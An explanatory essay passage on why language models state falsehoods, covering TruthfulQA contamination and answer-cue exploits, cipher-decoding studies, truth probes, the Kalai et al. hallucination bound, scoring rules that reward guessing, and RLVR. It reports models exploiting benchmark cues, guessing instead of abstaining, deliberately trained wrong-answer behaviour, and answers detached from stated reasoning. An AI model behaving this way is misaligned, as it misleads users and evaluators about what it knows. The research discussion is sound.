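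It is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects greater truthfulness, because models may have seen the benchmark during training. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) mentions evidence of such contamination. This would inflate the scores, and it would also mean that the questions no longer test whether a model chooses the correct answer over the likely one. Once enough web pages print the questions with their correct answers, the correct answer is also the likely one.

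*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed a further flaw in the multiple-choice version. A simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions, by using patterns in the answer options. For example, some options were paraphrases of one another, and others stood out as the odd one out. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer.

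That version has problems too. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a small language model, trained to choose between the answers without seeing the question, was right 83% of the time. The researchers also gave a simple statistical classifier six features of each answer, such as its length and the number of hedges and negations, and it told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. Negation was the most useful feature. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

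This isn't entirely a flaw in the benchmark, since "No" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception. But a model that had only learned to sound sceptical would also score better. Namjoo and colleagues removed pairs until the six features were almost useless, which left 476 of 790. The flaws cast more doubt on recent high scores than on the original result, because a model that exploited such cues would have done better than chance on the multiple-choice questions, and the models of 2021 did not.

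### Solutions that are unlikely sentences

A wrong answer about mirrors or knuckles might also come from missing knowledge. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using tasks whose prompts contain everything the model needs, in *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression is another name for next-token prediction). One task was decoding rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet. Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, and how often people write the decoded sentence should not affect the answer.

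They predicted that it would make a difference anyway, and they used Bayes' rule to explain why. Given a coded message x, the best guess is the plain text y that maximises

P(x|y) · P(y)

where P(x|y) measures how well y fits the code and P(y) is how probable y is as a piece of writing. If the model could decode perfectly, P(x|y) would be zero for every y but one, and P(y) would be irrelevant. When the model is unsure of the decoding, several candidates remain and P(y) helps to choose among them. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models carry out this calculation, only that we should expect them to behave as if they did.

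One test sentence, coded in rot-13, asks whether people are building "a bridge of their owl". In rot-13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's decoding favours "owl" by 20 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as probable after "a bridge of their". The combined odds are then 50 to 1 in favour of "own", which is wrong. If the decoding favoured "owl" by 100,000 to 1, the combined odds would be 100 to 1 in favour of "owl", which is right. So the better a model is at the task, the less the likely answer misleads it.

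GPT-4 did answer "own". It also changed a plan to collaborate with "otters" into one to collaborate with "others". On a set of sentences altered this way, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the likelier sentence more often than the correct one.

The main experiment used a hundred sentences from a news site, the same sentences with some words replaced by unlikely ones, and a third version in which the words were also shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was 97% accurate if the result was a probable sentence and 53% accurate if it was not. The models could spell nearly every word correctly, so trouble with letters doesn't explain the failures.

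GPT-4 also did worse on rare tasks. When asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, it was right 33% of the time. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it was never right. When decoding a message whose letters had been shifted by ten places instead of thirteen, it sometimes produced a famous quotation instead of the message. In one case, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

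People also decipher a message better when it makes sense, and a proofreader may well read "owl" as "own". But a person who knows the cipher and is in no hurry can check each letter. McCoy and colleagues required the model to answer immediately in most of their tests. They claim that some cases are harder than others for a language model, not that any are impossible.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tasks with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model to write out its reasoning before it answers. On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy was 92% for the most probable sentences and 47% for the least probable. It did about as well on the least probable sentences as GPT-4 had done on the most probable, but it was still much less accurate on improbable sentences than on probable ones.

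The effect of rare tasks mostly disappeared with o1-preview. When asked to form a word from the second letter of each word in a list, it scored 99.9%, while GPT-4 had scored only 3%. The researchers suspected that such tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made some harder. When asked to sort words that all began with the letter i, o1-preview again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also tended to write more reasoning when the correct answer was improbable. The user sees only the length of that reasoning, not its content.

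*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested several other models on shift ciphers and found a similar pattern. The models did better on English words than on nonsense strings, and their accuracy fell from the first letter of the output to the third. GPT-4o was an exception when the shift was three and the words were English, perhaps because it had memorised that version of the cipher, the one Julius Caesar used.

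Much stronger models have replaced o1-preview since 2024, so its 47% is weak evidence of the size of the gap today. The calculation above suggests that the gap should shrink wherever models become more reliable at the task. McCoy and colleagues also suggest letting a model run code. A short program decodes "owl" as easily as "own", although the model still has to copy the result without changing it to a more likely word.

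### Languages with no speakers

In these ciphers, the tendency towards likely text causes errors. Zimmerman and colleagues tested a broader claim, which they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, that surface regularities are enough to explain everything a model writes. They described invented languages to the models, gave no examples of text in them, and designed the rules so that a correct response would look very different from ordinary writing.

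They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, the Llama 3 base model, and Qwen3. They ran Qwen3 with and without written reasoning and counted these as two models. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule.

One set of prompts used a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. A model might use these pairs only because it has just seen them, so the researchers compared three requests. The first asked for an ordinary story, the second showed the list but still asked for an ordinary story, and the third presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The table gives the median share of each output's letter pairs that were on the list.

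| Model | No list | List shown, ordinary story | List shown, story in the new language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The low figure for Qwen3 with reasoning is misleading because it counts the model's reasoning, which is in English. Without the reasoning, the share rises to 62.9%. In four of the five cases, what the prompt said about the list mattered far more than the list's presence. The exception is Llama, for which chance could explain any increase in rare pairs between the stories it wrote after merely seeing the list and those it wrote in the new language.

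Another rule required the models to add an irrelevant verb next to each main verb and mark it with the ending *-qw*. All five produced some of these double verbs. When a second version of the rule explicitly required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning, the verbs in each pair became less similar in every model's output. The models also marked fewer verbs correctly, so trying to meet the new requirement may have made them worse at marking.

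The hardest rules required translating between two invented systems. In one, *-qw* marks the past, *-jx* the present and *-kz* the future, while in the other *-jx* marks the past, *-kz* the present and *-qw* the future. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. All five models gave answers closer to the correct translation than random strings were. A second translation task used mainly digits and punctuation, so the answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer and sometimes matched it exactly. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

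Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that this refutes the strong parrot hypothesis, "even for base-model LLMs". Their case is convincing for the best models. Nobody had written in these languages before, and a search of eight large collections of training text found nothing relevant. It is hard to see how habits of wording alone could lead a model to correctly translate a tense into an unfamiliar system.

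The case is much weaker for base models because it rests on Llama, which failed the story test and the harder translation. Llama did beat random strings on the easier translation, but a model could do that by repeating fragments of the prompt. The clearest successes came from models with post-training, and the most impressive ones from a model that reasons in writing. So the results show what language models can do, but not how much of it comes from next-token prediction.

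The same experiments show how strongly language models tend toward ordinary text. Merely displaying the rare letter pairs detectably increased their use in every model. The best predictor of failure was whether a rule excluded normal English. Writing a story in rare letter pairs involves only one main instruction, but it was harder for most models than the double verbs, which involve two or three. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that part of the difficulty lies in which kind of plausibility controls the output rather than in what the model has learned.

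### Signals of truth inside the model

If that is right, a model might contain the correct answer and still produce a false one, without intending to deceive. Like Yudkowsky's actress, it could represent internally that a broken mirror has no effect on luck, and still continue a superstitious writer's page by saying that it brings seven years of bad luck.

We could say that a model represents the truth of a statement if some pattern in its internal activity depends on whether the statement is true, across many subjects and wordings, and affects what the model computes next. The pattern must also track the truth when popular belief is wrong, or it might only represent what people believe.

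Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a pattern without telling their method which statements were true. One of the co-authors is Dan Klein, who now promotes the label "plausibility engine". They turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and recorded the model's internal activity for each. They then searched for a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the activity, that gave the two statements scores p₊ and p₋ between 0 and 1 and made this quantity as small as possible:

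[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The left-hand term is zero when the scores add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The other term penalises a score of 0.5 for both, which would be consistent but wouldn't show which statement is true.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly. Its accuracy also stayed high when the prompt led a model to give wrong answers, which suggests that the correct information was still in the model when the output didn't reflect it.

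But other properties besides truth also satisfy the formula. Suppose the direction tracks what most people believe. If most people think a broken mirror brings bad luck, the "yes" statement scores 1, the "no" statement scores 0, and the formula gives zero, just as it would for truth. Popular belief is right often enough on ordinary questions that such a direction would look accurate. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) argues more broadly that the method may pick out whichever feature is most prominent in the model's activity, even if that feature has nothing to do with knowledge.

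In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark took a more direct approach by training probes on simple statements labelled true or false, such as ones about which country a city is in. Probes trained on one subject often worked on another, and the researchers could make a model treat false statements as true by changing its internal activity. They also included negated statements such as "Paris is not in Japan", which help separate truth from probability because they are true but hardly anyone would write them.

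*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes could usually recover the correct answer from the middle layers even when the output was wrong. This is a clear case of a model representing the truth while producing something else, but it is also an easy one, because the models had the right answers before they were trained to give wrong ones. A model that learned a myth from millions of pages may never have had the right answer.

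The quality of the labelled statements matters too. A probe trained to separate TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones could do fairly well just by detecting negation. Namjoo and colleagues cite a 2026 argument that such flaws also distort the data researchers use to steer models by changing their internal activity.

A deeper limitation of labels is that people have to supply them. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Researchers then showed that a bacterium causes most of them. Suppose someone had trained a language model on the medical literature of 1975, and a probe had given a low score to the statement that stress causes ulcers. The probe would have been wrong according to the labels of the time.

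## Why fitting a text distribution produces false statements

A model trained on papers by doctors who wrongly blamed ulcers on stress would repeat their mistake. But even a model fitted to text without any falsehoods will still produce some, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

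Researchers call plausible but false statements like this one hallucinations. The proof explains why a base model produces them, and a separate argument about exams is meant to explain why finished chatbots still do.

### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues consider only plausible strings, such as well-formed sentences about someone's birthday. They divide these into valid strings, V, and errors, E. They then imagine a test called Is-It-Valid, in which the test-taker labels each item as valid or not. Half of the items are valid strings, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text. The other half are errors, with each error in E equally likely to be drawn.

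Any language model can serve as the test-taker. The rule is to label a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and to reject it otherwise. The researchers prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false;
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model labels wrongly;
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors;
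- δ is the gap between how often the model's output consists of strings above the threshold and how often the training text does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text consists of true statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often in the long run. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 possible errors. A model has memorised 800 of the birthdays from the text. It gives those 800 statements 80% of its probability and spreads the other 20% evenly over all 365 dates for each of the remaining 200 people.

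Each of those guesses has a probability of 1 in 365,000, just under the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the model rejects all the false statements and the 200 true ones it has not seen. These 200 make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The statements above the threshold account for 80% of both the text and the model's output, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because guesses make up 20% of its output and 364 out of 365 of them are wrong.

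The proof treats strings above and below the threshold separately. The test draws each error with equal probability, so an error above the threshold adds only 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv. But the model produces that error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err. Below the threshold, the model wrongly rejects every valid string. If δ is small, it also produces strings from below the threshold about as often as they occur in the text. Almost all of the strings it produces there must be errors, since there are only |V| valid strings and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

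The inequality applies in only one direction. A calibrated model that never wrote anything false could also identify false statements, provided that these greatly outnumber the true ones, but a model that is good at identifying them might still write some.

### Facts that the text mentions once

We can estimate how often the next statement will contain a fact missing from a text, even though we can't count the missing facts by looking at the text. If we remove one statement at random, the others lack its fact exactly when that fact appeared only once. So the share of statements whose fact appears once is a good estimate of how often the next statement will contain a new fact. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

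In the birthday example, a model needs to read about 1,600 statements to see 800 of the 1,000 people, because some people appear more than once. About 320 of those statements, or 20%, are about someone who appears only once. This matches the 20% of people the model has not seen.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connected this estimate to hallucinations. They proved that a base model whose probabilities match the text well will produce false statements of this kind at a rate close to the share of facts seen once. Their analysis did not include prompts or the option to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both and showed that the earlier result is a special case of their own. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, we should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

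The model's errors concern people it never saw, not the people it saw once, all of whom it has memorised in this example. The 20% is an average over questions in which each person comes up as often as they do in the text. The model gets Einstein's birthday right, which comes up often, but is almost always wrong about the birthday of someone who appears nowhere in the text.

For limited data, the exact theorem is weaker. With 99% probability,

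err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. If sr is 20% and δ is 0, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, and a hundred million guarantee 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises everything it has seen and guesses evenly about the rest. Its error rate is close to sr, so the bound can't be much higher in general.

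Kalai and Vempala's theorem explains falsehoods about facts that nobody could work out and perhaps only one person wrote down, as in "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". It doesn't explain invented references, such as the economics article that ChatGPT recommended to The Irish Times' columnist. Real articles usually appear in many places, including bibliographies and the writers' own websites, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to invent references. They suggest that a network may be too small to store every title along with everything else.

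### Clean text, whole documents and "I don't know"

The proof assumes that all the training text is true. Real text contains mistakes, and a model that repeats them, such as the myths in TruthfulQA, makes errors in addition to those the bound predicts.

The proof also doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time. In the proof, a model is a set of probabilities for whole documents, and any such set can also be written as a series of next-token probabilities. Kalai and colleagues remark that people speak one word at a time too. A different kind of model that fitted the same text equally well would have the same problem, so this result doesn't support critics who blame hallucinations on "autocomplete".

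Lowering the temperature doesn't help either. It can remove mistakes that authors make independently, but no author gave the birthdays of the missing 200 people. A model asked for one of their birthdays at a temperature near 0 would probably repeat the same wrong date each time.

A model can avoid the bound by not answering. One that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is useless and fits the text very badly. Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful system that answers from a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and otherwise writes "I don't know". Both systems have a large δ because they write "I don't know" far more often than it appears in the text.

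Adding statements like "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to prevent false statements. People write "I don't know" when they don't know, and someone who mentions a birthday usually knows the date. A base model learns how often people admit ignorance about a subject, which has little to do with what the model has stored.

The researchers have described this result in ways that seem to conflict, but each description is right for a different kind of model. Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* quotes Santosh Vempala, who worked on both papers, as saying that hallucinations "are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". This is right for base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the later paper, calls their inevitability a misconception because models can abstain. That is right for a model that later training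 has taught to abstain.

### What calibration means here

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. A model can be calibrated in this sense and still say "I don't know" whenever its confidence is low. The bound uses a different, weaker condition on how often the model writes certain strings, namely that δ is small. So "calibrated models must hallucinate" doesn't mean a model has to misjudge its own knowledge.

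Next-token training tends to keep δ small. Suppose the strings above the threshold make up 80% of the text, but the model gives them only 70% of its probability. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss. A model that can make this simple adjustment will probably learn to.

When a person's birthday is missing from the training data, equal probabilities for all 365 dates accurately represent the model's uncertainty. The model looks overconfident only after the sampling program picks one date, because the user then sees only that date.

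The main evidence on real models comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, whose charts both papers reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and they matched less closely after reinforcement learning. This fits the theory, but the evidence is limited because it covers one old model choosing among the letters A to D. As Kalai and Vempala point out, that is quite different from writing free text.

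They also describe post-training as reducing hallucinations but worsening calibration. The charts show only the worse calibration. A model can become less calibrated by abstaining more, which prevents errors, or by becoming more confident in its guesses, which doesn't. For example, a model that told everyone they were born on 7 March would be badly calibrated and nearly always wrong.

### Exams that reward guessing

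Even if post-training can teach a model to abstain, Kalai and colleagues think the way developers grade models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365, while saying "I don't know" scores 0.

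"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, in which models fix real software bugs. The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to grade answers on a scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than an answer rated fair that contains a hallucination.

In *Astral Codex Ten*, Scott Alexander makes a similar argument from his school days. He guessed on multiple-choice questions, but never wrote "John Smith" when asked who had negotiated a treaty, although the name had perhaps one chance in 10,000 of being right. He was too embarrassed to, and *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that models feel no embarrassment. He adds that training rewards right guesses and does not punish wrong ones. That describes the exams better than it describes next-token training, where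 any probability a model gives to a wrong date leaves less for the right one.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence target, t, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t. For a model that is 60% sure, the targets have these effects:

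| Target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | abstain |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have also used penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the target because no single penalty suits every use, and a model can adapt to a scoring rule only if the rule is in its instructions. They call this adaptation behavioural calibration.

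OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. Graded on accuracy alone, o4-mini is ahead by two points. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. The newer model was still right on fewer than half of the questions it answered, so under that rule it should also have abstained more often.

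### How strong is the argument about exams?

The argument shows the best strategy for a test-taker who wants a high score. A model follows that strategy only if its training rewards it in the same way, and the paper does not test this experimentally. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, called the work "entirely theoretical". OpenAI concedes in its own summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, the engineer Chris Hay offers a plausible link between training and guessing. He says that reinforcement learning gives a model a "cookie" for each right answer and so never teaches it to admit ignorance.

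But developers choose their own training rewards. OpenAI evidently produced a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA while the major benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining, and it was only two points less accurate than the older model. This suggests that developers can reduce guessing without waiting for new benchmarks, although the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled test. The benchmarks may matter more commercially, because a company that gives up two points of accuracy could look worse than its rivals.

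Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, objects that a model can also abstain too much, since one that answers every question with "I don't know" is not very useful. The confidence target partly addresses her objection, because a model that always abstained would score 0 and a well-informed one could score much higher. Vempala himself warns against the more drastic remedy of lowering the penalty for "I don't know" during next-token training, because it might have other unwanted effects.

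Getting a model to follow a stated confidence target has also proved difficult. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), earlier methods that reward right answers and penalise wrong ones train in a single risk tolerance that the user can't change afterwards. One method put the target in the prompt, but this didn't make the model behave differently for different targets. The paper proposes a method intended to fix this.

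### How often recent models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, already uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The benchmark has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

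The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. The table shows approximate results for four models from 2026.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 33 | 50% |
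| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 26 | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |

The scores, and the shares of correct answers for GPT-5.5 and Fable, come from Artificial Analysis. The hallucination rates for Gemini and Opus come from the website Live in the Future, a weaker source, though its figure for GPT-5.5 agrees with Artificial Analysis's scores. The other figures follow from these by arithmetic.

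GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.7 but scored lower because it hardly ever abstained. Fable scored much better than either, mainly because it answered more questions correctly, but it still guessed on about three in four of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* likewise attributed that model's lead in 2025 mainly to its accuracy. Scores have risen quickly, but at least some of the best models still guess on most of the questions they can't answer correctly.

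When the four models answered, they were right 61% to 74% of the time. With a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.75, all four would have scored below zero for the same answers. These figures can't show whether the models would have abstained more under a stricter rule.

MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, has the lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark, at 1%. OpenAI argues that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to assess how far that knowledge goes. But a model that declined nearly every question would also have a low rate, so this figure alone is little evidence of how well MiniCPM5-1B recognizes its limits.

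### Facts without a pattern and answers that follow from rules

The bound is strongest for facts like birthdays, which can't be inferred from the rest of the text. The theorem about facts seen once assumes that the right answer to each question is random and independent of the others. Real facts are seldom so isolated. An article that mentions someone's star sign narrows their birthday down to about a month, and a model that uses such clues will make fewer errors than the theorem predicts.

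This limit has little to do with human ability. Someone who had read the same text wouldn't know the 200 missing birthdays either. Each of those 200 people knows their own birthday, but most of them don't know the 800 that the model has learned. Search can supply a missing fact, but Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

For sums, the result of the same inequality depends on whether the model has learned to add. If it has only stored a table of sums, it can't identify the right answers to sums outside the table, so the bound applies much as it does to birthdays. A model that has learned to add classifies every sum correctly, which makes err_iiv zero, and the bound then permits a model with no errors. Kalai and Vempala write that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts, such as that 572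 is less than 120,523.

Models do make mistakes on such questions, but for other reasons. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters don't appear individually in its input. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. Assuming the two models had similar training data, the difference came from how they worked out the answer.

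The training text cannot contain a new discovery, which raises the question of whether stating one counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no notion of truth beyond the documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The later paper allows V to include valid strings that nobody has written, so a correct new theorem would not count as an error.

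Some answers follow from known rules but are infeasible to compute. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a coded message, where the correct decoding is determined but no efficient method can find or even recognise it without the key. Is-It-Valid is then as hopeless as it is for birthdays, and a calibrated model that tries to decode the message will nearly always be wrong.

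## Training on correct answers, and whether it adds ability

DeepSeek-R1 could count the Ds in DEEPSEEK because it spelled the word out letter by letter. But every extra step is also another chance to go wrong. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned this into a general argument against language models in talks he gave in 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

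(1 − e)ⁿ

The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct falls exponentially as n grows. At an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun thought that only a major redesign could solve the problem.

Developers have since made models much better at long problems by training them on answers that a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or only brings out those the base model already had.

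### Do errors have to compound?

LeCun's formula assumes that every token is equally risky, that errors are independent, and that an answer can't recover from an error. The first assumption overstates the risk, because most tokens carry hardly any. For example, a model is unlikely to get "of" wrong after "the square root". A fairer estimate would count only the steps where a solution could realistically fail.

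The assumption about recovery matters more. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error (e), and once a solution has gone wrong, each further step has a 20% chance of fixing it (r). In a long solution, the probability p of being on the right track settles at the value that one more step leaves unchanged:

p = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)r, so p = r/(r + e)

Here that is 0.20/0.21, or about 95%, however long the solution is.

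Models sometimes correct themselves. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The question comes from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of a diamond ring, golf clubs, a garden spade and candy hearts. The model first arrived at a negative number of residents, wrote that there must be an error, and started again. It also rejected its second attempt, which ended in the equation 900 = 1,924. Its third attempt gave the correct answer, 73.

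The final calculation contains two errors that cancel out. The ownership figures add up to 2,024, but the model wrote 1,924, and it then subtracted 805 instead of 905. The model had caught two impossible results but missed these addition errors. Yue and colleagues also picked this solution from 2,048 samples, so it shows that a base model can recover from errors, but not that it does so reliably. LeCun's formula is still a reasonable guide where mistakes leave no visible sign.

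### What one training step does

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model's outputs more probable when a verifier accepts them. A verifier is a procedure outside the model that decides whether an answer is correct, such as a set of tests for a computer program. In GRPO, a widely used version of RLVR, one update works like this:

1. The model writes several complete solutions to the same problem, say eight, by sampling from its current probabilities.
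2. The verifier gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the solution's advantage. If two of the eight solutions are correct, each of them has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so that the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage become more probable and those in the others less probable. It usually limits how far one update can go.

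The program then repeats this with other problems. The model learns from the results of its own attempts, as Silver and Sutton recommend, although it starts from human text.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, set the two kinds of training side by side. Next-token training on example solutions maximises

Σ log π(y|x)

where x is a prompt, y is the solution in the training data, and π(y|x) is the probability the model gives it. Reinforcement learning maximises

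Σ E[R(x, y)]

where the model samples y itself, R is the reward, and E is the average over the model's own samples. The second formula doesn't mention what anybody wrote.

In the Moon example, suppose the model gives "Neil" a probability of p, and a verifier accepts only "Neil". The expected reward is then p, so RLVR pushes p towards 1. Next-token training would stop at 0.9, because one writer in ten wrote "Buzz". If nine in ten had written "Buzz", next-token training would lower p to 0.1, but RLVR would still push it towards 1. The proof that a model can't beat its best author assumes that the model matches the authors' frequencies, so it doesn't apply here.

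Training rewards correctness only as far as the verifier can judge it. A verifier that compared final answers would have accepted the AIME solution, and the update would have made its two slips more probable along with everything else. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at different points and measuring how much the probability of the final answer changed. After RLVR, Qwen2.5-3B was more accurate, but in 19 of 40 tasks its answers depended less on the reasoning than before. In 18 tasks, cutting the reasoning short made almost no difference to that probability by the end of training.

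Training the model to answer directly worked about as well where its reasoning had become both unimportant and too vague to follow, so some of these tasks evidently didn't need written steps. A little prior training on good worked solutions, or an extra reward for useful reasoning, largely fixed the problem. Without such measures, a correct answer from a model trained this way is poor evidence that its reasoning is sound.

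### Solving a problem once in many attempts

To find out whether RLVR adds ability, researchers need to know what the base model could do beforehand. One attempt per problem reveals little, because a model that solves a problem one time in fifty will usually fail. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers draw n samples for each problem, count the number c that are correct, and average this quantity over all problems:

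1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

Yue and colleagues used this measure to compare base models with RLVR-trained versions. The table shows one of their experiments, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on another 821.

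| Stage of training | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before RLVR | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the trained model was nearly three times as likely as the base model to succeed at the first attempt, but with 256 attempts per problem it solved about 43 fewer problems. The last 300 training steps mainly improved its first attempts at the training problems.

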